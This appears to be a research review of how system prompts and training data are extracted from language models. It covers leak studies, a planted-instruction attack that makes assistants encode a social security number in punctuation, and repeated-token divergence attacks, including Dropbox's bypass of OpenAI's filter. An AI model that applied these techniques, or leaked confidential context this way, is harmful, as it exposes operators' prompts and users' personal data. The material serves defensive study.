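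Dong and colleagues tested all 9,328 combinations of 212 system prompts and 44 known attacks. For each combination, they generated one answer with greedy decoding and 16 by sampling. The system prompt leaked under at least one method in 37 percent of combinations for GPT-4o, 46 percent for Qwen2.5-32B, 47 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 66 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. About half of GPT-4o's leaks occurred only under sampling, so a test that used greedy decoding alone would have missed them.

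The researchers flagged an answer as a leak if its wording overlapped enough with the system prompt. They then used another language model to find translated and encoded leaks, and validated this procedure on 500 answers they labelled by hand.

In both studies, the researchers knew what was in the context, so they could tell a real prompt from an invented one. They had more trouble ruling out recitation, because both groups took their prompts from public collections and the models may have trained on some of them. Running the same attacks without the prompt in the context would show how much the models could produce from their weights. Copying is still the more likely explanation for most of the leaks, because the output had to match the particular prompt in the context, not just any prompt in the collection.

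### Predicting a leak before the first token

Dong and colleagues also wanted to know whether a coming leak is visible inside a model before it starts to answer. They recorded the internal state at the last token of the input and used it to train a linear probe, a very simple classifier. If $h$ is a list of numbers taken from the internal state, the probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(Wh+b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

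where $W$ and $b$ are numbers set by training. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the predicted risk of a leak. The researchers counted a combination as risky if the model leaked in any of its answers.

Probes trained on three open models were tested on system prompts and attacks that were not in their training data. Their AUROC was 0.936 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.928 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.904 for Qwen2.5-32B. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen leaking case higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 0.5. Probes with random weights scored close to 0.5. In Qwen2.5-7B, the signal became clear about a third of the way through the layers, and 128 training examples were enough for a useful probe.

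The probe works before the model produces any text, so a provider could use it to detect attacks. Its success also shows that much of what determines a leak is already present when the model finishes processing the request. But the test with new prompts and attacks included only eight new attacks, all from the same benchmark as the old ones.

The probe results are evidence only that the model's internal state contains information correlated with later leaks. Dong and colleagues call this an "intent" to leak, but the information could concern the type of request, the type of system prompt or the model's general readiness to comply. The researchers say they are far from explaining the mechanism. The probe also cannot distinguish copying from recitation, because its training labels recorded only whether the prompt's contents appeared in the output.

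### A random code as proof of copying

Serpa and colleagues tested models with a secret that was not in any training data, so the models could not have recited it from memory. They gave each model a system prompt with a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to extract the code, and only an exact copy counted as a success. There are about $5 \times 10^{28}$ possible codes, so a model could not have guessed the right one.

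The agent targeted 363 models listed on 6 October 2026 by OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. It obtained the code from 296 of them, or 82 percent, and failed to get it from 50. The other 17 were unavailable or unsuitable for a text conversation.

Many of the successful requests were ordinary language tasks. Asking for a French translation of the instructions got the code from 116 models in a single message, and asking for the instructions in simpler English got it from another 67. Most of the foreign-language captures used French, but the agent tried French first and removed every captured model from the queue, so it tried other languages only on the more resistant models. These counts therefore don't show that models are especially weak in French.

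Eight in ten is the share of models that leaked the code at least once, not the chance that a single attempt will succeed, because one success counted as a capture however many attempts had failed. The code was also a random string, and a model that leaks one might be less likely to leak a credit card number. However, partial and encoded copies did not count, so some models that never output the exact code may have leaked part of it.

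Recent models from the leading developers did considerably better. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 were among the 50 that kept the code, but Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which are also new, gave it up. Late in the study, the agent held about 2,700 conversations, mostly with models that were still resisting, and got the code from only one more. Serpa and colleagues caution that this shows only that their techniques failed.

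For the models that did leak, there is no reasonable doubt about the source of the text. But the researchers have since published the code in their paper, so anyone repeating the test on later models will need a new code.

### Information that leaks without copied text

A model can refuse to reveal a secret and still leak it through its answers to other requests. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put a secret number in the context of eight commercial models and told them to keep it private. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret, which covered four numbers with five different requests for each. But the researchers could often work out the secret from the models' answers to harmless requests, such as one for a list of random numbers.

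Their proposed explanation is suppression. A model told to protect the number 42 tends to avoid writing 42 at all, even in a list where it should sometimes turn up by chance. The researchers measure this for an $N$-digit secret as

$$S = 1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}}$$

where $P(\text{secret})$ is the share of the $N$-digit numbers in the model's output that equal the secret. A value of 1 means that the secret never appears, and 0 means that it appears as often as chance would predict.

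A missing number is hard to spot in one short list, so the researchers trained a small language model, the decoder, to find the pattern. They gave the target model secrets they had chosen, collected its answers, and trained the decoder to predict each secret's digits from those answers. They then tested the decoder on answers it had not been trained on. For each target model and length, the standard test used 1,000 random secrets, with ten answers to each request per secret.

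The decoder recovered every two-digit test secret for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is a weak test, because there are only a hundred two-digit numbers and every test value had appeared in the decoder's training data. With four digits, where nearly all the test values were new, the best recovery rates were still 82 percent for Opus and 44 percent for Gemini. With eight digits, the best decoder got 41 percent of individual digits right for Gemini, against 10 percent by chance. For GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, the decoder recovered nothing measurable at four digits or more.

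Two further findings support the suppression hypothesis. When the context contained several numbers of the same length, the decoder could recover only the protected one. For Opus, the decoder got 64 percent of the digits right under a long, emphatic confidentiality policy, but only 5 percent, no better than guessing, under a brief instruction. Gemini suppressed the number almost completely under every wording. Across the eight models, those that suppressed the number more also tended to leak more, though this mostly reflects the gap between the models that leaked a lot and those that barely leaked.

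The researchers chose the secrets at random and knew every one, so recitation from training data cannot explain the results. However, they reported the combinations of request and decoder that revealed the most. Creative writing and conversation revealed almost nothing about the secret numbers. An attacker would also have to know the secret's length, identify the model and query it many times in advance.

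The same approach worked to some extent on personal information. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of facts about a user and trained a classifier to infer from the model's routine answers whether a particular fact had been in the context. The classifier's rate of correct detections was 32 percentage points higher than its rate of false alarms. The difference was 6 points for a language model that looked for the fact in the text of the answers. The test covered only one user profile.

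Fairoze and colleagues also tried a more active attack on a personal assistant with a nine-digit social security number in its files. The assistant never disclosed the number when they simply asked for it, so they used planted instructions to make it encode each digit as a quantity of punctuation. Opus leaked the first digit in 68 of 70 trials and the other eight digits in 52 of those 68. Gemini leaked the first digit in 62 of 70 trials and the other eight in 29 of those 62. Opus usually reasoned about the number openly before encoding it, so a simple search of the output would have found the number in 69 of its 70 trials. The same search would have missed Gemini's leaks because Gemini never wrote the number out.

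### Recovered prompts with no original

Zheng and colleagues report the highest leak rate, 100 percent of 41 commercial models tested in January 2026. An AI agent chose from 28 kinds of request and made up to 20 attempts on each model. Their verification is the weakest, however, because for most models they had no original prompt to compare with the answers and instead measured whether the answers agreed with one another.

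The consistency score was the average of two similarities between embeddings of the answers, one for answers to the same kind of request and one for answers to different kinds. A score of at least 0.7 counted as a successful extraction. The success rate depends heavily on this threshold. It would have been 73 percent at 0.8 and 46 percent at 0.85.

Even a consistent answer may not come from a system prompt, because a model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest is likely to describe itself that way however the question is put. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter's API, where the customer normally supplies the system prompt, so some of the models may have had no hidden instructions to leak. Only one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, returned what looked like the actual wording of a prompt. For 68 percent of the models, the recovered text contained only a basic identity and general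 guidelines.

In a few cases, the researchers had original prompts to compare with the extracted text. The text extracted from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to a prompt that its developer, xAI, had published. The text extracted from part of the coding assistant Claude Code had a similarity of 0.94 to text that others had recovered by unpacking the software. These matches are good evidence of real leaks, especially where they include specific rules and product details.

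In a controlled test, the researchers supplied the system prompts themselves. When the prompt contained no instruction to keep it secret, the average similarity between the original and extracted text was 0.72. This is hard to interpret because the prompts consisted largely of common principles and categories of refusal, so a model with no prompt might have scored fairly well by describing itself. As with memorization, the researchers needed to compare the results with those from the same models given the same requests but no system prompt.

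Zheng and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.94 between the consistency of answers and their similarity to the original prompt. They could calculate this only where an original prompt existed, so it does not show that consistent answers are genuine when there may be no prompt.

There is direct evidence that some of the recovered text did not come from a prompt. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer. StepFun's model Step3 named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on how the agent asked, yet the extraction counted as a success, with a score of 0.77. A real system prompt is unlikely to name three developers. Zheng and colleagues suspect that Step3 was trained on the output of other companies' models, in which case its supposed instructions came at least partly from its weights.

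## Training instructions that surface as if they were a prompt

A model that has memorized instructions from its post-training data may output them when someone asks for the system prompt, or when nobody has asked for anything, and the text can look like a leaked system prompt.

Barbero and colleagues got OLMo 2 to output instructions for rounding each integer in a list to the closest power of 2. The instructions include a definition of powers of 2, several examples and a description of the answer format. In a chat window, a user could easily mistake them for the hidden instructions of an arithmetic tool. The context contained no such instructions, but OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contains them in much the same words, with a different list of integers.

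### Why the chat template acts as a cue

If developers introduce the chat template's markers only in post-training, a post-training prompt follows every marker that opens a user's turn in the training data. When the input ends at that marker, the model is therefore most likely to generate another prompt of the same kind.

This rarely matters in ordinary use, because the user's message follows the marker and the model writes only the assistant's turn. But anyone who runs an open model can end the input right after the marker, which is how MAGPIE worked in 2024.

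Xu and colleagues mainly wanted to produce training data. Meta had released the weights of its Llama-3-Instruct models but not the data it had used to fine-tune them. The researchers had the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions write user messages from the bare template, without any example questions, then put each message back into a complete template to get an answer. Producing the two datasets took 206 and 614 hours of GPU time. Llama-3-8B base models fine-tuned on MAGPIE data did better than Meta's chat version on one test of chat ability, AlpacaEval 2, although Meta had fine-tuned its version on more than 10 million examples.

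The method worked even on models whose training had skipped the user's side of each dialogue. Xu and colleagues suggested that models keep an implicit memory of what instructions are generally like, and left the question for later research. A model with such a memory could write new questions in a familiar style without reciting old ones. Finding out whether the models were doing this or reciting required comparing their outputs with the training data.

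### A million outputs from OLMo 2

In October 2025, Barbero and colleagues compared outputs from the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 with its training data, which is public. They gave the model only the opening markers of its chat template, sampled a million outputs and searched the 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each output.

The result depends heavily on what "closest" means. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

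$$s(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(A,B)}{\max(|A|,|B|)}$$

Here $\text{Lev}(A,B)$ is the edit distance and $|A|$ is the number of characters in $A$. In its Gemini 2.5 report, Google counted a text as approximately memorized when the similarity was above 0.9, and Barbero and colleagues used the same threshold.

This measure works poorly for exam questions. Suppose a model reproduces a 100-character question perfectly, but the training example continues with 200 characters of answer options and working. The edit distance is 200 and the longer text has 300 characters, so the similarity is 0.33. Similarly, OLMo 2 returned a question about a bank loan almost word for word but left out the options and the calculation, and the best similarity by edit distance was 0.43.

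The researchers therefore also compared embeddings of the texts, made with the model gemini-embedding-001. They measured the similarity of two texts by the dot product of their embeddings. They removed the template's markers first so that the shared format would not raise the scores. They chose a threshold of 0.95 by reading pairs of texts at different scores and judging where the resemblance became indisputable.

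The question about $12^3 \times 6^4 \div 432$, with its four made-up options, had a similarity to its source of 0.986 by embedding and 0.699 by edit distance. The second score would put it well outside the usual definition of memorization. String matching found negligible memorization among 100,000 outputs. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of the memorization that embeddings detect.

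That estimate partly reflects a broader definition. In one output, a girl called Emily was 54 inches tall last year and grew 4 inches more than her brother. In the closest training example, she was 55 inches tall and had a sister. The pair scored 0.95. The model has plainly learned something specific about Emily, but the problem it wrote has different numbers and a different answer. Someone worried about the theft of valuable training data would reasonably count this as extraction, but it would be odd to do so when measuring whether a model recites phone numbers, where one wrong digit makes the output useless.

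The study also lacks the comparison with outside texts that [Cooper and colleagues] recommend.

With 939,000 examples, even a newly written exercise about discounts or pizza slices may closely resemble one of them. The similarity scale is also compressed, so loosely related texts can score high. A one-line question about a Kurt Weill song scored 0.75 against a long passage about a Stephen Sondheim song. The individual matches are more convincing than the total, because a model is unlikely to produce the same odd sum with the same garbled working by chance.

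Barbero and colleagues tested the template's effect by comparing 1,000 outputs that followed the opening markers with 1,000 that followed only the token for the start of a text. The average best match was 0.892 with the template and 0.857 without it. This fits the idea that the template cues the model to reproduce post-training data, but the difference is modest, and the averages do not show how many more outputs crossed the 0.95 threshold.

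Which examples come out depends on more than the template. Some fine-tuning examples had very close matches among the million outputs and others had none. The researchers found that an example was more likely to come back if similar text appeared in pretraining or midtraining, or if the fine-tuning data contained several versions of the same problem. So the markers may sometimes bring out text that the model had largely learned before it was trained on chat templates.

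### How a model learns the questions

Since supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model only on the answers, it is surprising that models recite the questions. Barbero and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which they describe as speculation. Let $Q$ be a question, $A$ its answer, $\theta$ the weights and $\eta$ the size of the training step. After one step that raises the probability of the answer, the probability of the question changes by approximately

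$$\Delta \log P(Q) \approx \eta \, \big(\nabla_\theta \log P(A \mid Q)\big)^{\top} \, \nabla_\theta \log P(Q)$$

Each $\nabla_\theta$ term is the direction of weight change that raises one of the two probabilities fastest. If the two directions partly align, the product is positive, and training on the answer also makes the question more likely. This is plausible for a worked solution that repeats the question's numbers and names. If the question also appeared in pretraining, where the loss covers every token, a simpler explanation is that the model learned it then.

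A model can also recite questions from its reinforcement-learning data, which seems even less likely because this training rewards the model for its answers, not for reproducing the questions. The researchers gave Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model with public reinforcement-learning data, the opening of its template and sampled 100,000 outputs. The model consistently wrote a question, then reasoning, then an answer. Some questions matched the training data word for word, including one that asked for the quotient of two polynomials.

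That model's template opens with plain English sentences about a conversation between a user and an assistant, so a cue can be ordinary text as well as a special token. Any wording that regularly came before the training examples might work.

Barbero and colleagues also measured the probability of the training questions before and after reinforcement learning. Many became more likely, and some rose from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. A tester would need about 300 billion samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing a text at least once at the lower probability, and about 300,000 at the higher one. But the researchers measured only training questions. Similar questions from elsewhere might also have become more likely as the model adapted to the format, so the rise isn't purely a measure of memorization. The researchers don't know what mechanism produces it.

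### Training another model on the extracted data

Extracted text can be useful for training even when it isn't exact. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 base model, one on the original data and the other on about 930,000 extracted examples that Gemini 2.5 had filtered and processed. The two versions scored similarly on most of the eight tests. The version trained on extracted data did better on school mathematics (78.5 against 73.8 percent) and worse on harder mathematics (17.1 against 20.8 percent). It scored far lower only on a test of following instructions (50.3 against 66.2 percent). The researchers think the extracted data contained too few instruction-following examples.

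They got a similar result with reinforcement learning. They trained a Qwen2.5 base model on 57,000 public problems, extracted 100,000 problems from the trained model, and kept 57,000 after filtering out faulty ones. A fresh copy of the base model trained only on the extracted problems did about as well on four mathematics tests as the model trained on the public ones.

These experiments show that the outputs are useful for training, but not that they are recited. MAGPIE's data was useful even though nobody had matched it to a source. Gemini's filtering may also have improved the extracted sets. Still, the results matter for distillation, the common practice of training one model on another's output. If the first model recites some of its training data, the second model trains on that data and may later recite it. A model such as Step3 could then produce instructions that its own developer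 never wrote.

Barbero and colleagues limit their claims to open models. A closed service adds the template's markers itself, so an outsider would have to imitate them. Other research suggests this is difficult but may be possible. The next well-known case involved a closed model and didn't depend on stopping the template early.

### The Claude Opus 4.5 "soul document"

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, Richard Weiss tried to extract its system prompt. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes his account. Weiss was used to Claude models making up sections at the start of their supposed prompts, but this time several answers included a section labelled "soul_overview", which seemed to him too specific to be made up. He regenerated one answer ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthetical remark.

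Weiss then recovered a text of about 14,000 tokens that described Anthropic's aims and the character it wanted Claude to have. He concluded that Anthropic had trained the model on the document rather than placing it in the system prompt. He used a feature that lets a customer write the beginning of the model's answer and have the model continue it. This method resembles the standard test for discoverable memorization, except that Weiss had no original text and took his openings from the model's earlier output.

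In later comments, Weiss gave further reasons to think the text was memorized. Some sections came out word for word the same from different starting contexts, including in a version that another user had extracted. The wording of the first sentence varied a good deal after the word "develop", but this usually didn't affect the rest of the paragraph. In contrast, 20 parallel attempts to continue past the apparent end of the document showed no agreement at all. Weiss still said he couldn't rule out a "consistent hallucination".

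On 2 December, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including by supervised learning. She said the extracted versions were not always completely accurate, but most were faithful. Anthropic staff had informally called it the "soul doc", and Claude had evidently picked up the name.

Anthropic published a full version, now called a constitution, on 21 January 2026. According to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the full version has over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times as many as the system prompt Anthropic had published for Opus 4.5. The extracted text would therefore have been around four times too long to fit in that prompt.

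The two documents begin similarly. Both describe Anthropic's position in the AI landscape as "peculiar" and its strategy as a "calculated bet", and they share 32 consecutive words explaining that bet, including a parenthetical cross-reference to another Anthropic document. A little later, the extracted text attributes most unsafe behaviour partly to "explicitly or subtly wrong values", while *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) has "overtly or subtly harmful values".

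Differences like this don't show how accurately the model recited its training text, because Anthropic has not published the version it used for Opus 4.5, and Askell had said in December that the document was still changing. For example, the extracted text gives the company's mission as developing AI that is "safe, beneficial, and understandable", while the constitution speaks of a safe transition through transformative AI. Anthropic may have rewritten the sentence, or the model may have recited it wrongly, since Weiss found the model's wording unstable there. The shared passages are easier to interpret, because the model produced them almost two months before Anthropic published the constitution.

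*Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the 2026 document, describes how the company uses the constitution at several stages of training and has Claude generate more training data to help later models learn it. This repeated exposure might explain why a model could memorize such a text so well, since repetition increases memorization of other texts. But the announcement doesn't specify how often the earlier version appeared in the training of Opus 4.5.

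### Telling copied, recited and invented text apart

The Claude case was unusually easy to settle because several kinds of evidence agreed. A tester can look for the same evidence elsewhere:

| Evidence | Copied text | Recited text | Invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples from one opening | Usually stable | Stable if the opening picks out one strongly memorized text | Usually varies |
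| A different or empty system prompt | Output changes with the prompt | Much the same text can return | Much the same kind of text can return |
| Errors in wording | Differences from text in the context | Small differences from a training text | No original to compare |
| Outside confirmation | The actual system prompt | Training data or the developer | No particular source |

Getting the same text repeatedly is weak evidence of memorization under greedy decoding, which should give the same output each time even if the model is making the text up. Repetition under sampling is stronger evidence, especially for long passages. If every token in a 1,000-token passage has a probability of 0.99, sampling at temperature 1 produces the passage about once in 23,000 attempts. To produce it nine times in ten, the probability per token has to be about 0.9999. Few texts are that predictable unless the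 model has memorized them or can copy them from its context.

The opening matters as much as the number of samples. OLMo 2's template markers could lead to any of 939,000 fine-tuning examples, so its outputs varied widely even though the model recited some of them. Weiss's openings came from one document, and the outputs matched one another. A tester who gets different text each time should therefore try a longer opening before concluding that the model is inventing it.

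Changing the system prompt is the best way to detect copying. The tester can insert a random code, as Serpa and colleagues did, and check whether the model repeats it. The tester can then remove the prompt and repeat the request. If the model produces the same supposed instructions with nothing but the request in its context, it didn't copy them. This works best with a downloaded model, because a hosted service may add instructions that the customer cannot see. Even if the test rules out copying, it doesn't show whether the model recited the text or invented it.

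Errors in wording are weaker evidence of recitation from memory. A dropped parenthesis or a changed number is typical of imperfect recitation, but models also make mistakes when they copy, as OLMo 2 often did when asked to repeat a passage. If separate samples agree closely for several paragraphs and always diverge at the same sentence, the model has probably memorized most of a particular text but not that part.

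Of these checks, only outside confirmation can identify the source. It comes from the public training data for OLMo 2, and from Askell's statement and the later publication for Claude. The evidence for Claude confirms the document as a whole but not every sentence. A match can also point to the wrong source if the model was trained on another model's output.

A model may also produce stable text because of a general tendency, such as describing itself and its values in stock phrases, rather than because it memorized a document. One control is to ask for a nonexistent but equally plausible document, using an opening of similar length. If the answers are equally stable, stability is not evidence of memorization. Weiss's attempts to continue past the end of the document served a similar purpose. With the same model and context, the outputs stopped agreeing as soon as the document ended, so a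 general tendency is unlikely to explain the earlier agreement.

### The domino problem in gpt-oss-20b

A case from August 2025 is harder to classify. The researcher Jack Morris sampled 10 million outputs from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, without giving it a task. He reported that the model wrote out a programming problem about dominoes and tried to solve it more than 5,000 times.

The context contained nothing for the model to copy, so it may have recited the domino problem from post-training data. Open-Reasoner-Zero also produced questions followed by attempts to solve them, and some of those questions were exact training examples. But nobody has confirmed a source for the domino problem. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card describes the pretraining data only as trillions of tokens focused on science, mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so there is no public dataset to search.

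A general tendency to write about programming could also explain the repetition. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave models minimal prompts with no topic and found that each family strongly favored particular topics. GPT-OSS models produced programming content 27.1 percent of the time and mathematics 24.6 percent. Their programming content was often relatively advanced, including dynamic programming, in which counting the ways to cover a grid with dominoes is a standard exercise. A model that writes millions of programming problems will therefore probably write many about dominoes, whether or not it has memorized one.

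Other models also keep returning to particular subjects. *AI Revealed Preferences*, an August 2026 study, gave 20 models complete freedom to write or use a computer.

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), models with programming tools and web access kept returning to the Mandelbrot set, the Game of Life and NASA missions. Models can share an interest in the Mandelbrot set without having memorized a document about it.

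Some evidence also suggests that post-training left gpt-oss with an unusually narrow range of behaviour. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025) reported that the model produced gibberish or ChatGPT-like text when the input resembled an ordinary document and lacked the chat markers. If so, a task followed by an attempted solution may be the model's default output when the input gives little direction. These were one person's informal tests, and they don't explain why dominoes came up so often.

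Comparing the 5,000 outputs with one another would narrow this down. If they share only the dominoes, habit is the better explanation. If they also share input limits, sample values and unusual phrases, they probably derive from one training text or a group of near copies. A search of public programming contests might then find the original. If the problem came from a private collection, only someone with access to OpenAI's training data could confirm it.

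## What models have done when fed long repetitions

A prompt that contains the same word thousands of times, or asks the model to keep writing one word, can bring out training text that nobody asked for. An almost empty prompt can do the same. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to recite web pages, program code and people's contact details by asking it to keep writing one word.

### Two kinds of repetition

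Attackers use repetition to extract both system prompts and training data. An attacker who wants the system prompt asks the model to repeat text that is already in its context. RepeatLeakage works this way, and it succeeds only if the model copies accurately. An attacker who wants training data can use a repeated-token input, a prompt that contains or asks for a very long run of the same token or short sequence of tokens. This attack works only if the model stops repeating and starts writing unrelated text, which researchers call divergence. Some of that text may be memorized training data.

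When a model follows a short request to keep repeating a word, its own output soon fills the context with hundreds of copies, so the prompt doesn't have to contain the long repetition.

### The 2023 ChatGPT experiment

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) first gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ChatGPT model they studied, random five-token snippets from Wikipedia to continue. Only 0.02 percent of the 50 million tokens it wrote belonged to passages that the researchers could find in a large collection of web text. The figure was 0.85 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that doesn't hold conversations. Either the chat model had memorized much less, or its post-training kept it from reciting what it had memorized.

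The researchers needed an input that would make the chat model continue text the way a base model does. In July 2023, they came across one, a request to repeat a single word forever. The model typically wrote the word several hundred times and then switched to other text. Most of this text was nonsense, but the model recited training text about 150 times as often as before.

OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers built a substitute from four public datasets that other developers had used for pretraining. It came to nine terabytes of text after they removed duplicate documents. To search it, they used a suffix array, an index that lists every position in a text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. Because the list is sorted, a computer can find a passage by halving the remaining possibilities at each step, which in principle takes only about 43 steps for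 nine trillion characters.

An output counted as memorized if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens that also appeared word for word in the collection. The researchers excluded monotonous strings such as lists of numbers. They chose 50 tokens after checking news articles written too recently to be in the largest datasets. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

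The researchers extracted over 10,000 unique memorized examples for $200. The model produced more than 93 percent of these only once, so it wasn't just reciting the same few passages. Several hundred were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000. The examples included the whole of Poe's "The Raven", abstracts of research papers, fragments of JavaScript and a Bitcoin address. The address is particularly good evidence of recitation because a model could not have guessed a random string. Some outputs mixed two memorized texts, such as two common software licences.

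The automatic search missed recited text that wasn't in the nine-terabyte collection. When the researchers looked for 494 outputs on the web by hand, they found 150, but only 70 were in the collection. The model may therefore have recited about twice as much text as the automatic search found.

Estimates of how much ChatGPT had memorized in total are much less certain. A statistical method gave a minimum of 1.5 million different 50-token passages. The researchers thought the true number was closer to hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text. This larger estimate assumes that further queries would have kept producing new passages as they did with GPT-Neo 6B, a smaller open model.

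### Personal data and the choice of word

The researchers also searched 15,000 outputs for personal details such as names, birthdays, phone numbers and addresses, and looked up each detail in their collection. They report that 16.9 percent of the outputs contained memorized personal information. Among outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8 percent had details they found in the collection.

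These figures are less reliable than the count of 50-token passages. An email signature with a person's phone number is unlikely to match by chance, but a common name or a birthday probably appears somewhere in nine terabytes of text whether or not the model memorized it. The same group later counted only phone numbers and email addresses and found them in 1,455 of 15,309 divergent outputs, or 9.5 percent. They used automatic detection, so the count may include details that the model invented. Even so, the experiment recovered real contact details of dozens of people.

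The model recited training text over 164 times as often when it had to repeat "company" as when it had to repeat "know". Some words made it diverge less often, and some led to less training text when it did diverge.

Only single-token words worked. The researchers measured this in GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct because OpenAI provided its token probabilities. After about 250 copies of a single-token word, the probability of another copy fell rapidly from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99 percent even after several thousand copies. The researchers could not explain the difference.

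### Divergence without recitation

ChatGPT was an unusual case. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) expanded the 2023 study for publication at the machine-learning conference ICLR. It reports a higher count for ChatGPT, 27,171 unique examples for the same $200, along with tests on other models.

All 12 open models tested diverged from the repetition, some much more often than others, but they almost never recited training text afterwards. LLaMA 65B did so in less than 0.14 percent of cases, and two Pythia models in less than 0.05 percent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44 percent of 3,750 attempts. Only 0.35 percent of the tokens in its divergent outputs belonged to passages from the web collection, which came from 23 documents. The attempts cost $113 in total, or about $5 per document, compared with less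 than a cent per example for ChatGPT.

A long repetition can therefore make a model lose its task without revealing any training data.

The attack failed on GPT-4, but fine-tuning made GPT-4 output far more memorized text. Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the chat models to continue text instead of conversing, using 1,000 passages already extracted from ChatGPT. They then prompted the models with random snippets from Wikipedia and counted only matches that were not in the fine-tuning data. The share of output tokens in these matches rose from 0.08 to 16.87 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 0.60 to 11.35 percent for GPT-4.

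GPT-4 could not have learned the many other texts it then recited from a thousand short passages, so those texts must already have been in its weights. Prompting it with a repeated word had not extracted them. This also explains why ChatGPT had looked so safe in the first test. Post-training had made it much less likely to recite what it had memorized, but had not removed the memorized text.

### Dropbox's tests and OpenAI's filters

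Engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products, found a related problem before the ChatGPT experiment became public. During a security review in April 2023, they discovered that repeated characters in a user's input could make a model ignore its instructions. Further tests in October suggested that repeated tokens were responsible. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes these tests and later ones.

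In one test, the engineers asked GPT-3.5 for the name of the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, repeated the word "dog" 16,000 times, and then asked about the meaning of life. The model did not answer the question about the film and repeated a single odd sentence about being a good person until it reached its token limit.

This is a security problem even if the model reveals no training data. A developer's instructions usually come before the user's text, just as the question about the film came before the repeated word, so a user who pastes in a long repetition might get the model to ignore those instructions.

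OpenAI began rejecting prompts with many copies of a single token around the time the ChatGPT study came out, in November 2023. The Dropbox engineers observed the filter on 4 January 2024 and got past it four days later with a string of two tokens, repeated 2,048 times. GPT-3.5 responded with a description of jq, a program for processing structured data, that closely followed the program's online documentation.

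The engineers counted 11, 43, 21 and 37 matching tokens in four sentences, all below the usual minimum of 50. Recitation is still by far the most likely explanation, because the program's name in the repeated string strongly hinted at the subject but did not supply the wording of four sentences from one web page.

On 9 January, GPT-4 responded to 12,000 copies of another two-token phrase with twelve verses from Genesis that closely matched the 2016 edition of the English Standard Version. The phrase contained a word for a young woman, and the verses describe one, which may be why the model produced them. The result was not fully repeatable, although 13,000 copies led to a similar response with further verses from Genesis, 2 Samuel and Esther. When the engineers asked GPT-4 directly for every known version of the first verse, it did not give this one.

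A long repetition made GPT-4 recite a Bible passage, which matters because the attack in the ICLR paper had failed on that model. The passage contains no private information, and the Bible is among the texts that a model is most likely to have memorized.

Dropbox's finding that repeated multi-token phrases can make a model diverge seems to contradict Nasr and colleagues' finding that only single-token words worked. Both may be right, because Nasr and colleagues asked the model to write the repetitions itself, while Dropbox put thousands of copies in the prompt. When the Dropbox engineers asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-word phrase forever, it wrote more than 10,700 tokens in under ten minutes without diverging. But the tests used different phrases, so they don't prove that the results differed because the repetitions were in the prompt rather than the output.

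Dropbox reported its findings to OpenAI on 24 January 2024, and OpenAI confirmed that both findings were cases of training-data extraction. By 29 January, the service also rejected prompts with repeated multi-token strings. OpenAI added a time limit for very long requests but did not confirm those as a bug.

Each filter blocked the kind of input that researchers had just reported. Yona and colleagues later designed an attack that causes the same internal fault without repeating any token, so a filter for repeated tokens would miss it. They did not measure how often the attack extracts training data.

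### Tests on newer models

There is much less evidence about models released since 2025. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports tests in which Gemini 2.5 Flash still diverged and GPT-5-mini kept repeating, but the researchers did not check whether Gemini's output contained training text.

Newer models also make mistakes when copying long repetitions in ordinary use. In 2025, Chroma tested 18 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, on long inputs. One task was copying a long series of repeated words. The models copied less accurately as the series grew, and sometimes refused or inserted random tokens. According to The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results*, Chroma benefits if models struggle with long inputs because it makes a database that supplies them with outside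 information. The task did not measure whether models recited memorized text.

Repetition may be only one of several ways to confuse a model into reciting memorized text. *Retracing the Past* (2025) describes attacks that make a model uncertain about the next token, and reports that this makes it more likely to recite training data. The paper also says that research on repeated tokens has not yet produced an extraction method that works reliably in different conditions.

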